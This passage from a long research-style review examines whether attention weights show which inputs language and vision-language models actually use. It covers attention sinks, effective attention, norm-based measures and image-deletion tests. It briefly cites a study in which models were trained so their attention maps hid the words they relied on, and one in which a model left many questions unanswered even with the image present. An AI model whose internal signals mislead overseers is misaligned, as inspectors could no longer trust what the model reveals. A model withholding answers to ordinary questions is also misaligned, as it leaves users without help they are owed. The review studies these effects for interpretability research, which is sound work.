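$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, KL is the divergence between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find a single set of parameters that works for every text.

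On long film reviews, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model, and their predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. Yet their attention weights diverged by an average of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention is fairly easy to manipulate in most of the tasks, though harder than the original search had suggested.

They also pointed out that the adversaries' weights were usually poor guides for the simpler model. Long film reviews give a cleaner comparison than the diabetes result of 0.503, which came from an adversary trained at a stronger setting of $\lambda$, where its own F1 had already fallen to 0.690. On the film reviews, the adversary at that same setting still scored 0.905, but the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights. Even so, the adversary's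 weights may correctly describe where its information comes from. Its recurrent layers could have moved the evidence from "waste" into the vector at "was", and the simpler model could not recover that evidence because it processes "was" on its own.

### Changing attention alone

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, raised a more fundamental objection to both critics and defenders of attention. They relied on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. To find this out, one has to intervene surgically, changing one variable while holding the other relevant variables fixed, as in measuring a direct effect.

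Grimsley and colleagues argue that "attention weights alone cannot be used as causal explanations" because the attention layer depends on everything the network computed before it. They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones.

This is too strong as a general claim about neural networks. A network is a program, and a researcher can overwrite any number in it while keeping any other number at its recorded value. Jain and Wallace did so when they replaced the weights and left the word vectors alone. This cut the link between the weights and the layers that normally compute them, but interventions on Woodward's account do override a variable's usual causes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites the same account in support of altering the parts of a mechanism one at a time. *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives the possibility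 of causal interventions as the reason researchers can study neural networks more rigorously than brains.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used such interventions to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early transformer language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional increase in the ratio, was therefore $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

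To measure how much of an effect like this passes through one attention head, the researchers could keep the original sentence but give the head the attention weights it would have had on the altered one. The resulting change is the indirect effect through those weights. Altering the sentence while holding the head's weights at their original values gives the direct effect, which here means the effect by every route except those weights. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried much of the bias. They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect.

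Their design also partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to arbitrary weights, because it substitutes weights that the model itself computes for a real sentence.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly in several small language models. In every head and layer, they added a constant to the pre-softmax match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the attention that function tokens received by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters. Early results for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, from only two random seeds, suggested that the change did harm.

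Yet inserting commas at clause boundaries did help the models predict later words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. Their results show that extra attention to these tokens did not help, but the models may still have needed the attention the tokens already received. The researchers also did not check whether attention had risen at the longer distances where they looked for benefits.

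Part of Grimsley and colleagues' worry remains after these experiments, because a researcher can change one part of a network precisely and still misread the result. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites examples of two opposite errors. Inserting a state from another run can overstate that state's importance, because it can change the model's behaviour through a direction in its vectors that the undisturbed model does not use. Removing a component can understate its importance if later components compensate and the removal has little effect.

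### Meanings of "explanation"

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the papers that followed Jain and Wallace's exchange with their critics. The papers' answers varied with the task and the type of model, and few of them studied multi-head attention. Researchers in the debate also disagreed about what an explanation has to do.

Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful, in the sense Jacovi and Goldberg later set out, and expected a faithful explanation to be more or less unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of alternatives is no objection to it, and human judges should assess its plausibility. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Vashishth and colleagues in which human judges agreed closely about whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the model's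 prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argue that whether attention counts as explanation depends on which kind of explanation one wants, and that the adversarial attention distributions should worry anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Kadem and Zheng, in their history of the field, credit them with resolving the dispute by separating plausibility from faithfulness, but the 2019 paper is less conclusive than that.

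Both sides in 2019 accepted that a good explanation should agree with other measures of importance. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared several established methods in 2021, found only slight agreement among them, and concluded that agreement should not be a criterion. If so, a low correlation between attention and gradients might come from a flaw in either one. In Jain and Wallace's own experiments, however, the two alternatives to attention agreed with each other reasonably well.

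Bibal and colleagues also separate explanations of a single decision from explanations of a model's general behaviour. We can learn something about how a model processes grammar from a head that regularly links verbs to their objects, but not why the model judged a particular review to be negative.

Whether attention weights can explain a model's output also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that in classifiers that read a single text, attention acted much like a simple gate, and the weights could not serve as an explanation. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, altering the learned weights made performance significantly worse. Answering a question about a picture is more like these tasks than like classifying a single text, so the 2019 results on film reviews may understate how much attention matters in vision-language models.

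The claim that training made a model rely more on the image is a claim about faithfulness. We cannot establish it by showing that people approve of a heat map, or refute it by showing that another heat map is possible.

### Weights and effects in newer models

Two studies from 2026 found that weights and causal effects also diverge in transformers. The first is about block attention residuals, a recent modification of the transformer. Instead of adding each layer's output to a token's vector, the model takes a weighted average of outputs from earlier stages of the network, and it learns how to set the weights. Like attention weights, these weights are easy to read off, but they show how much a layer draws on earlier layers, not which tokens it draws on.

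Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested a model of this kind with 0.6 billion parameters on a task that required looking up a value in a short list and choosing among four answers. Javadov removed one group of earlier outputs at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. In the feedforward networks, the output of the current block of layers had the largest weight (0.603), and removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The initial token vectors had a weight of only 0.228, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38. The most recently completed block had a weight of about 0.09, and removing it had no detectable effect.

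The mismatch may be less severe than these averages suggest. Removing the initial vectors had little effect outside the first third of the layers. Few other outputs are available to the model in those early layers, so the initial vectors' weight there may have been well above the average of 0.228. Javadov also measured the weights only at the final token of correctly answered examples, but averaged the effects over all 200 examples. The study covers one trained model of this type and one artificial task, on which the model answered 54% of questions correctly.

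The second study looked at attention over tokens. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. An elliptic curve is a curve such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank describes how many independent families of rational points it has. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The model's input was a list of 128 numbers associated with the curve, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$. For most primes $p$, $a_p$ comes from counting the curve's points modulo $p$. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others.

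The models were right about 99% of the time. Konda used activation patching to find out which positions mattered. For a curve of rank 1, he replaced the internal vector at one position with the vector from a curve of rank 0, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for the rank 0 curve. An effect of 0.034 means the output moved 3.4% of the way.

| Position | Effect of patching | Attention in one first-layer head |
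|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

This head gave hardly any attention to position 31, the most influential position, and the position it attended to most had little effect. The other three heads in the layer may have attended to position 31 more, so the table does not prove that the model as a whole ignored it. But Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers.

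At a coarser level, attention did match influence. Of the 200 first-layer heads in 50 separately trained models, 198 attended more strongly to prime positions than to the rest, and prime positions did matter most, though three of the ten most influential positions were composite. The study is named after a known formula that weights each $a_p$ by $\log p / p$, which some feedforward neurons had learned almost exactly. That formula gives position 11 about twice the weight of position 31, so the small effect of position 11 is a little surprising. The exact order of the positions may depend on which 200 pairs of curves Konda used.

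### Comparing a model before and after training

Almost all of this work concerns whether attention explains the output of one model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial experiment is an exception because it compares two trained models. It shows that training can change attention greatly while leaving predictions almost the same, so a shift in attention does not imply a change in output. But the adversary's training rewarded different attention, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. The experiment therefore does not show how often fine-tuning changes attention greatly while barely changing predictions.

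It also doesn't show that the two models relied on the same words. Testing that would require changing the input, but Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the models only on unaltered texts. Bibal and colleagues describe a more direct case, in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The attention maps no longer highlighted those words, but the models continued to use them.

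Two other findings apply almost directly to comparisons before and after training. Attention can differ between models that differ only in their random seed, so a small shift after fine-tuning may be due to chance. If vectors mix information from several tokens, attention to a token does not reliably show where the information came from, either before or after fine-tuning.

The low correlations from 2019 do not easily extend to changes caused by training. They compare different words in one text, as processed by one model, whereas a claim that fine-tuning increased reliance on the image compares the same source in two models. A measure can be wrong about which source matters most and still correctly show that one source has come to matter more. If attention overstated the importance of the image by the same factor before and after training, a rise in attention would correctly indicate a rise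 in reliance. Critics of attention would have to argue that training changes the relation between attention and reliance. Defenders would also need further evidence, because the experiment with the simpler model showed that one model's weights were informative, but not that the difference between two models' weights is.

Javadov's results happen to allow a rough comparison of this kind, because the study included a control. This was an ordinary transformer of the same size, which Javadov ran with weights over earlier outputs set by a fixed formula. The table shows the weights in both models and the fall in log-probability when Javadov removed each group of outputs:

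| Group of outputs, and where the model uses it | Weight, control | Weight, trained | Effect of removal, control | Effect of removal, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vectors, attention | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.001 | 0.130 |
| Initial vectors, feedforward | 0.042 | 0.228 | −0.001 | 6.382 |
| Latest completed block, attention | 0.035 | 0.099 | −0.006 | 0.016 |
| Latest completed block, feedforward | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
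| Older blocks, attention | 0.083 | 0.368 | 0.043 | 1.885 |
| Older blocks, feedforward | 0.083 | 0.083 | −0.018 | −0.193 |
| Current block, attention | 0.840 | 0.338 | 2.643 | 2.444 |
| Current block, feedforward | 0.840 | 0.603 | 8.824 | 1.254 |

In all seven rows where the weight differs between the models, the effect of removal differs in the same direction, although two of those differences are too small to mean much. The sizes do not match, since a rise of 0.19 in weight goes with a rise of 6.4 in effect in the second row, while a fall of 0.50 in weight goes with a fall of only 0.2 in the seventh. The agreement in direction may not hold for attention to an image before and after fine-tuning, because these two models were trained separately and the weights apply to layers instead of tokens.

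## How can attention and use change independently of each other?

In Javadov's two models, inputs with larger attention weights usually had larger effects when removed, though the sizes did not match. The attention mechanism does not guarantee even this, because an attention weight is one of several quantities that determine how much a token contributes to an answer, and training can change any of them.

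### Weight times value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write what token $j$ adds to a head's output at token $i$ as

$$a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

The vector $f(x_j)$ is what token $j$ would add if it received all of the head's attention. The score of a given answer, such as "four" in the hole-counting task, rises along some direction in vector space, and $u_j$ is the component of $f(x_j)$ in that direction. The token's contribution to that answer is then $c_j = a_j u_j$, where we omit the index of the current token.

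If fine-tuning changes the weight by $\Delta a$ and the value component by $\Delta u$, the contribution changes by

$$\Delta c = (a + \Delta a)(u + \Delta u) - a u = \Delta a\, u + a\, \Delta u + \Delta a\, \Delta u$$

where $a$ and $u$ are the base model's figures. A comparison of attention maps measures only $\Delta a$. The table shows a base model and two possible results of fine-tuning:

| Model | Weight | Value component | Contribution | Change due to weight | Change due to value | Change due to their product |
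|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | | | |
| Tuned, version A | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tuned, version B | 0.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

In version A, the token receives twice as much attention but contributes what it did before. In version B, the attention map is unchanged but the token's contribution doubles. Someone who looked only at attention would wrongly conclude that the model's use of the token changed in version A and stayed the same in version B.

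We have good reason to expect value components to change, because they depend on the value and output matrices, which reinforcement learning changed at least as widely as the query and key matrices in *PRISM*. They also depend on the vector $x_j$, which earlier layers produce, and on the direction that favours the answer, which later layers determine. Fine-tuning a later layer can therefore change $u_j$ even if the head and everything before it stay the same.

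Attention weights sometimes account for most of a change in performance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models at the point in training when they abruptly learned a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence. They took the attention weights from the first saved version of a model that could do the task and inserted them into the version saved just before it, which kept its own value and output matrices. Replacing the weights of a limited number of heads, chosen for their effect on the answer, recovered most of the later version's performance. However, the two versions were at most 1,000 training steps apart, so the value vectors may have had little time to change. Longer fine-tuning could give a different result.

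### Measuring the value vectors as well

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a correction called norm-based analysis, which measures the length of the whole term, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x_j)$ was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal weights could add terms whose lengths differed about thirteenfold.

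The correction mattered most for the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Earlier studies had found that it receives a lot of attention in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its attention weight and the length of its vector tended to move in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so heavy attention to the separator added little. The correlation for ordinary words was only −0.06. They also found that rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75) but did not receive more attention (0.06). Common words such as "the" therefore contribute less than rarer ones, but BERT's attention maps do not show this difference.

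They then tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, using human annotations of which words correspond. The lengths matched the annotations better than the attention weights did. This is independent support for the measure, although a translation model need not rely on exactly the words that people would pair up.

Length leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of a head's or layer's output each token supplies along the direction of that output. For a single head with output $o_i$,

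$$\frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the token's vector and the output. These contributions sum to 1, and a token that works against the output has a negative one. Take the earlier example of an image patch with a weight of 0.88 and the vector (0.1, 0), and a word with a weight of 0.12 and the vector (0, 3). If we ignore the output matrix, the word supplies about 94% of the output.

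In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. Leaving out the first token of each text raised the figure to 44.9%, and adding direction raised it to 83.4%. The researchers also erased tokens' value vectors in four language models, starting with the tokens that a given measure ranked highest. Erasing tokens with large contributions damaged predictions more than erasing tokens with large attention weights. However, a token's contribution describes only its share of a layer's output, and later layers may make little use of that output.

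### Attention sinks

The first token distorts the figures for Llama because it is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head must still distribute attention when no token is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers (2026)* defines a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and what it contributes, so high attention alone does not make a token a sink.

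*One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows why sinks let a head do almost nothing. The length of a mixture of vectors cannot exceed the weighted sum of their lengths:

$$\Big\| \sum_j a_{ij} v_j \Big\| \le \sum_j a_{ij} \|v_j\|$$

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a value vector of length 0.1, and the rest to tokens with value vectors of length 1. The weighted sum of these vectors then has length at most 0.19. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vectors of real sinks are 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head.

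Image tokens can also be sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some image tokens receive heavy attention even though they are unrelated to the word being processed. These tokens have unusually large activations in the same few dimensions as the first token of a text.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for such tokens in ten vision-language models. They used questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking each object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention for an image token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per picture met this test, and together they held 66% of the attention on the image. Sinks held 2% of image attention in one InternVL model and 24% in another with the same vision encoder but a different language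 model, so the language model seems to be the main cause.

The researchers traced the effect to the keys. The key of a visual sink points in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink, which is a text token. When they gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91–97% of the attention on the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

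They then adjusted the sinks' keys to remove this alignment and left the queries and value vectors unchanged. In the four models with strong visual sinks and ordinary attention, attention went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10–21 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. Before the adjustment, in the layer where the visual sinks were strongest, they had held 29–77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3–16% of the attention output, measured by length.

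Sinks could therefore mislead anyone who compares a model before and after training. If fine-tuning turned a few image keys towards or away from the text sink's key, the image's attention mass could change by ten points or more with hardly any effect on the answers. In FrozenLake, the mass rose by little more than one point. There is no evidence that sinks caused that rise, and InternVL3-8B, whose language model is also from the Qwen2.5 series, had almost no sinks. But researchers can easily check whether sinks caused a change by reporting the attention mass with and without them.

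Zhang, Martin and colleagues also redirected the freed attention to the rest of the image. Attention to the relevant object rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy did not change. Moving attention from a useless place to the right one may therefore make no difference to a model's accuracy.

However, some tokens that attract extreme attention do strongly affect the output. In most layers of the Gemma-4 models, tokens can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text sink is too far back for the question to reach. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers. The same adjustment to the keys changed the answer probabilities far more in these models. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a sink with a long value vector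 can dominate a head's output, while one with a short vector has little influence.

Even short value vectors can have a function. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens. Shrinking it towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions of the many tokens that each receive a little attention. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also found structure in the short value vectors of sinks, and improved performance by rotating head outputs towards them. These results are compatible with the finding that visual sinks are dispensable, because removing the visual sinks left the text sink in place and sent more attention to it.

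### Different weights with exactly the same output

Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that when the input is long enough, different weights can give exactly the same head output. The weights are then not identifiable, meaning they can't be worked out from the head's output even if the value vectors are known.

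Attention weights can change without changing a head's output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with one-dimensional values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the middle token is an image patch and the other two are words, the attention on the image can be anything from 0 to 1 without affecting the output, as long as the two words split the rest equally.

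In general, suppose a head attends over $n$ tokens with value vectors of $d_v$ dimensions. A set of changes $\delta_j$ to the weights leaves the output the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition gives $d_v$ equations, one for each dimension, and the second adds one more because the weights must still sum to 1. With $n$ tokens there are $n$ unknowns, so when $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change have no effect on the output. For 10,000 tokens and 128 dimensions, there are at least 9,871 such directions.

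The weights must also stay non-negative, so $a_j + \delta_j \ge 0$ for every token, which limits how far they can move. A token with a weight of 0.0001 can lose at most 0.0001, and a head that gives nearly all its attention to one token may have very little room for change. Some room remains because the softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but the number of directions does not indicate how much.

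In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that the proof ignores how a head produces its weights. The match scores come from queries and keys with only $d_k$ entries each, so the table of scores for all pairs of tokens can have at most $d_k$ independent rows. Many alternative weights would require more. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 sets of alternative weights per review, and every set required more than the 64 independent rows the head could provide.

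This makes the problem less severe than the number of directions suggests, but does not remove it. The researchers built their alternatives at random, so the head may still be able to produce others. Bhardwaj and colleagues still considered ordinary attention weights too ambiguous to interpret. Neither paper shows that fine-tuning tends to change weights in ways that have no effect.

### Effective attention

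Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. They call the remainder effective attention:

$$a^{\text{eff}} = a - P a$$

Here $a$ is the list of weights for one current token, and $P$ projects it onto all the directions that satisfy the first condition above, $\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. So if the value vectors are the same, two sets of weights with different effective attention produce different head outputs.

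The individual effective attention values are harder to interpret. They sum to 0.86 in the example and can be negative in other cases. The third token has three times the effective attention of the first, although the head weighted them equally. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so ordinary and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. Brunner and colleagues tested texts of up to 128 tokens and found that, beyond 64 tokens, the correlation between the two kinds of attention fell as length increased.

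Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, examined BERT after fine-tuning it on five language tasks, including judging a sentence's sentiment and deciding whether one sentence implies another. With effective attention, the separator no longer dominated on most tasks, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight. This matches the norm-based result from Kobayashi and colleagues. The two methods give different results for the special token at the start of the text, which kept its weight in effective attention but contributed little in the norm-based analysis.

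They also compared each layer's attention before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most in both ordinary attention, as an earlier study had found, and effective attention. The pattern was therefore not created by weights that could not affect the output, which is encouraging for anyone who uses attention to locate the effects of training. But the result shows only which layers changed, not whether the model gave more attention to one part of the input than before.

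The texts were also short. With 128 tokens and 64 dimensions, the correction removes at most half of the possible directions of change. With 10,000 tokens and 128 dimensions, it would remove about 99% of them. Sun and Marasović's finding may not hold for a model that processes long documents or high-resolution images.

### Information that has already moved

A token is the sole source of its value vector's contents only in the first layer, although the discussion so far has treated it as the source in every layer. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each vector inside BERT depends on each input word. After one layer, a token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of this dependence. The share fell to 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of vectors depended more on some other word than on their own.

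Yet a linear transformation followed by a search for the nearest match still identified the original word from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. The vector at "holes" can therefore be recognisable as "holes" even though it depends mostly on other parts of the input. The percentages for this dependence are estimates of sensitivity to small changes, not literal amounts of information.

BERT's tokens can attend in both directions, but in most vision-language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens. If the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can take in information from the image, but not the reverse. Late attention to the image therefore tends to understate how much the image matters, as it did in the study of safety verdicts.

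Training can change where this transfer happens. Suppose that in the base model the number of holes moves directly from the image to the final token. After fine-tuning, the number moves to the word "holes" in an early layer, and from there to the final token. Attention from the final token to the image falls, although the answer depends on the image as much as before. Measuring attention to the image from every word of the question would reveal part of the change.

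Training can even separate attention from use almost completely. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the trained models' accuracy still depended on words they hardly attended to.

### Later layers and competing answers

Later layers can amplify, ignore or cancel an attention head's output. This is one possible explanation for why a model can answer wrongly even when its deep layers attend to the right part of an image, which Liu and colleagues call "seeing but not believing". To test whether models were failing to use evidence they had located, the researchers darkened the parts of each image that received little attention in the layers whose attention maps best matched human annotations. They then asked the model the same question about the altered image.

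Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. Telling a model to attend to the visual evidence raised or lowered that share by less than one point. The researchers conclude that the models hold reliable evidence internally but underuse it.

For four of the eight models, however, the attention maps came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because extracting the originals' own maps caused memory problems. One of these four had the largest gain, 11.1 points, which shows that highlighting helped but not that the model's own attention was on the evidence. The Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own maps, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. These gains fit the researchers' explanation better, although darkening a picture could also help simply by removing distracting detail.

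Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, found a similar gap between attention and use in text, and then intervened inside the model. They used questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying passage, and altered each passage in two ways. One version contained a plausible but false answer, such as that Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, is in Africa. The other had a dash in place of the answer. The models answered from the passage in the first case and from memory in the second.

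For each kind of answer, the researchers identified the set of components that affected it most directly, which they call a circuit. About ten attention heads were enough to account for most of the effect on answers from the passage. Answers from memory required more than 30 heads, and feedforward networks mattered more for them. The two circuits had little overlap.

In each model, at least one head in the passage circuit attended sharply to the answer's position in the passage. It still did so when the model answered from memory and a dash had replaced the answer. From an attention map alone, the model would seem to be using the passage in both cases. The product of attention weight and value explains part of the difference, since the head attended to the same position but the token there no longer named a continent.

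Competition from memory explains more of it. The researchers increased attention to the answer's position by multiplying the highest match score in the passage by ten, in every head of the three most important attention layers. For 92% of the questions, the models then gave the answer in the passage instead of the one from memory. That answer was a dash in these passages, so the models presumably produced one.

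In a second experiment, Basu and colleagues left attention alone and stopped the feedforward networks that mattered most for memory from directly affecting the output. The models then answered 68% of the questions from the passage. They used the passage more without attending to it more, because the competing answer from memory had become weaker. Fine-tuning could have the same effect by weakening a model's memory of certain facts. It could also raise attention to a passage without changing any answers, if the increase were too small to outweigh memory. The tenfold increase in match scores was drastic, so it does not show that a modest rise in attention would be enough to change answers.

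### Several routes to the same answer

When several heads carry the same information, as they often do, extra attention in one of them may add little. Suppose a model is choosing between "four" and "six", and its heads together give "four" a score 5 points higher. The softmax converts this lead to a probability of 0.993 for "four". If one head then attends more to the image and adds 0.6 to the lead, the probability rises only to 0.996. If the two scores had been equal, the same 0.6 would have raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.65. The effect of extra attention in one head therefore depends on what the other heads contribute.

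Training can also redistribute work among heads. One head's attention to the image may fall by half while another head passes on a larger value vector with no change in its attention. Baherwani and colleagues found that a new ability usually depended on several heads with complementary patterns. In the repetition task, one head attended to the previous token and another copied the token that should come next, and the model needed both. A study that follows only the head with the largest shift in attention could easily miss this combination.

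Redundancy also complicates experiments that disable one head at a time, whereas replacing the picture changes the information on every route at once.

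## What happens to the answer when the source is removed, replaced or blocked?

Because replacing a picture affects every route at once, the test works even if nobody knows which heads carry the information. Researchers also delete sources, set them against each other, or block attention to them, and each of these tests measures something slightly different. For a FrozenLake picture with four holes, the tests would look like this:

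| Test | Change to the input or the model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the image tokens | Whether the model needs a picture to give its answer |
| Uninformative replacement | Show a grey rectangle | Whether the answer depends on what the picture contains |
| Swap | Show a picture with six holes | Whether the answer moves to "six" |
| Conflict | Keep the picture and add a caption that gives the number as six | Which source prevails when the two disagree |
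| Attention knockout | Keep the picture but stop chosen tokens from attending to it | Whether those tokens need direct access to the image |

### Deleting or blanking the picture

Deleting the picture is the easiest test to run, but the answer may change either because the model lacks information or because a question about a missing picture is unlike anything in its training. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that a LLaVA model's accuracy on 300 two-way questions fell from 94% to 50% without the pictures. Without them, the model gave the negative answer every time, so the 50% did not come from random guessing. When the researchers blacked out parts of each picture at a rate of 50%, accuracy was still 88%.

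Some models give no answer when the source is removed. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 78.9% of questions without the image, but also to 38.4% of questions with it. If researchers count empty responses as wrong answers, a model that has merely stopped responding will seem to rely heavily on the image.

Other questions don't need the image. At least one of the five models in the same study answered correctly without it on 2,190 of 4,751 questions. That count includes lucky guesses by any of the five. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for guessing by computing the share of above-chance accuracy that survives deletion:

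$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Without images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 83% of its accuracy on a benchmark called BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of another, MathVerse. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%, so the model needed the images far more on BLINK.

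A grey rectangle keeps the input's usual format, but it isn't always neutral. If the question is how many holes there are, a blank picture supports the answer "none". Irrelevant text can also affect the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on questions that models could answer from memory, such as who directed a film. When an unrelated passage came first, the models did not use the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. Replacing a useful document with an irrelevant one might therefore measure distraction as well as the loss of the document.

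In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), replacing the images with black or white ones lowered average accuracy by only 2.2 points in models trained with one kind of reinforcement learning and 0.4 points in models trained with another. The models often reached the right answer by making up values that should have come from the image or by using hints in the question's wording. The small losses may therefore reflect the choice of questions as much as how much the models rely on images in general.

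Ye and colleagues also used blank pictures during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with a grey canvas in place of every diagram. Their results give the following accuracies:

| Model | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with grey canvases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Trained with real diagrams | 0.413 | 0.109 | 0.304 |
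| Trained with grey canvases | 0.300 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

Training with grey canvases more than doubled the model's reliance on diagrams, measured by the fall in accuracy, even though the model received no diagrams during that training. It presumably improved at some other part of the task, such as reasoning about geometry, that only helps when a diagram supplies the facts. About half of the gain from real diagrams also appeared on questions where the base model already gave a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey canvases produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. A model can therefore come to rely more on images without getting better at processing them.

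### Swapping in a picture with a different answer

When researchers delete or blank a picture, they can predict only that the answer will get worse. If they swap in a different picture, they can predict which answer the model should give instead, and a model that is confused by a strange input is unlikely to give that answer.

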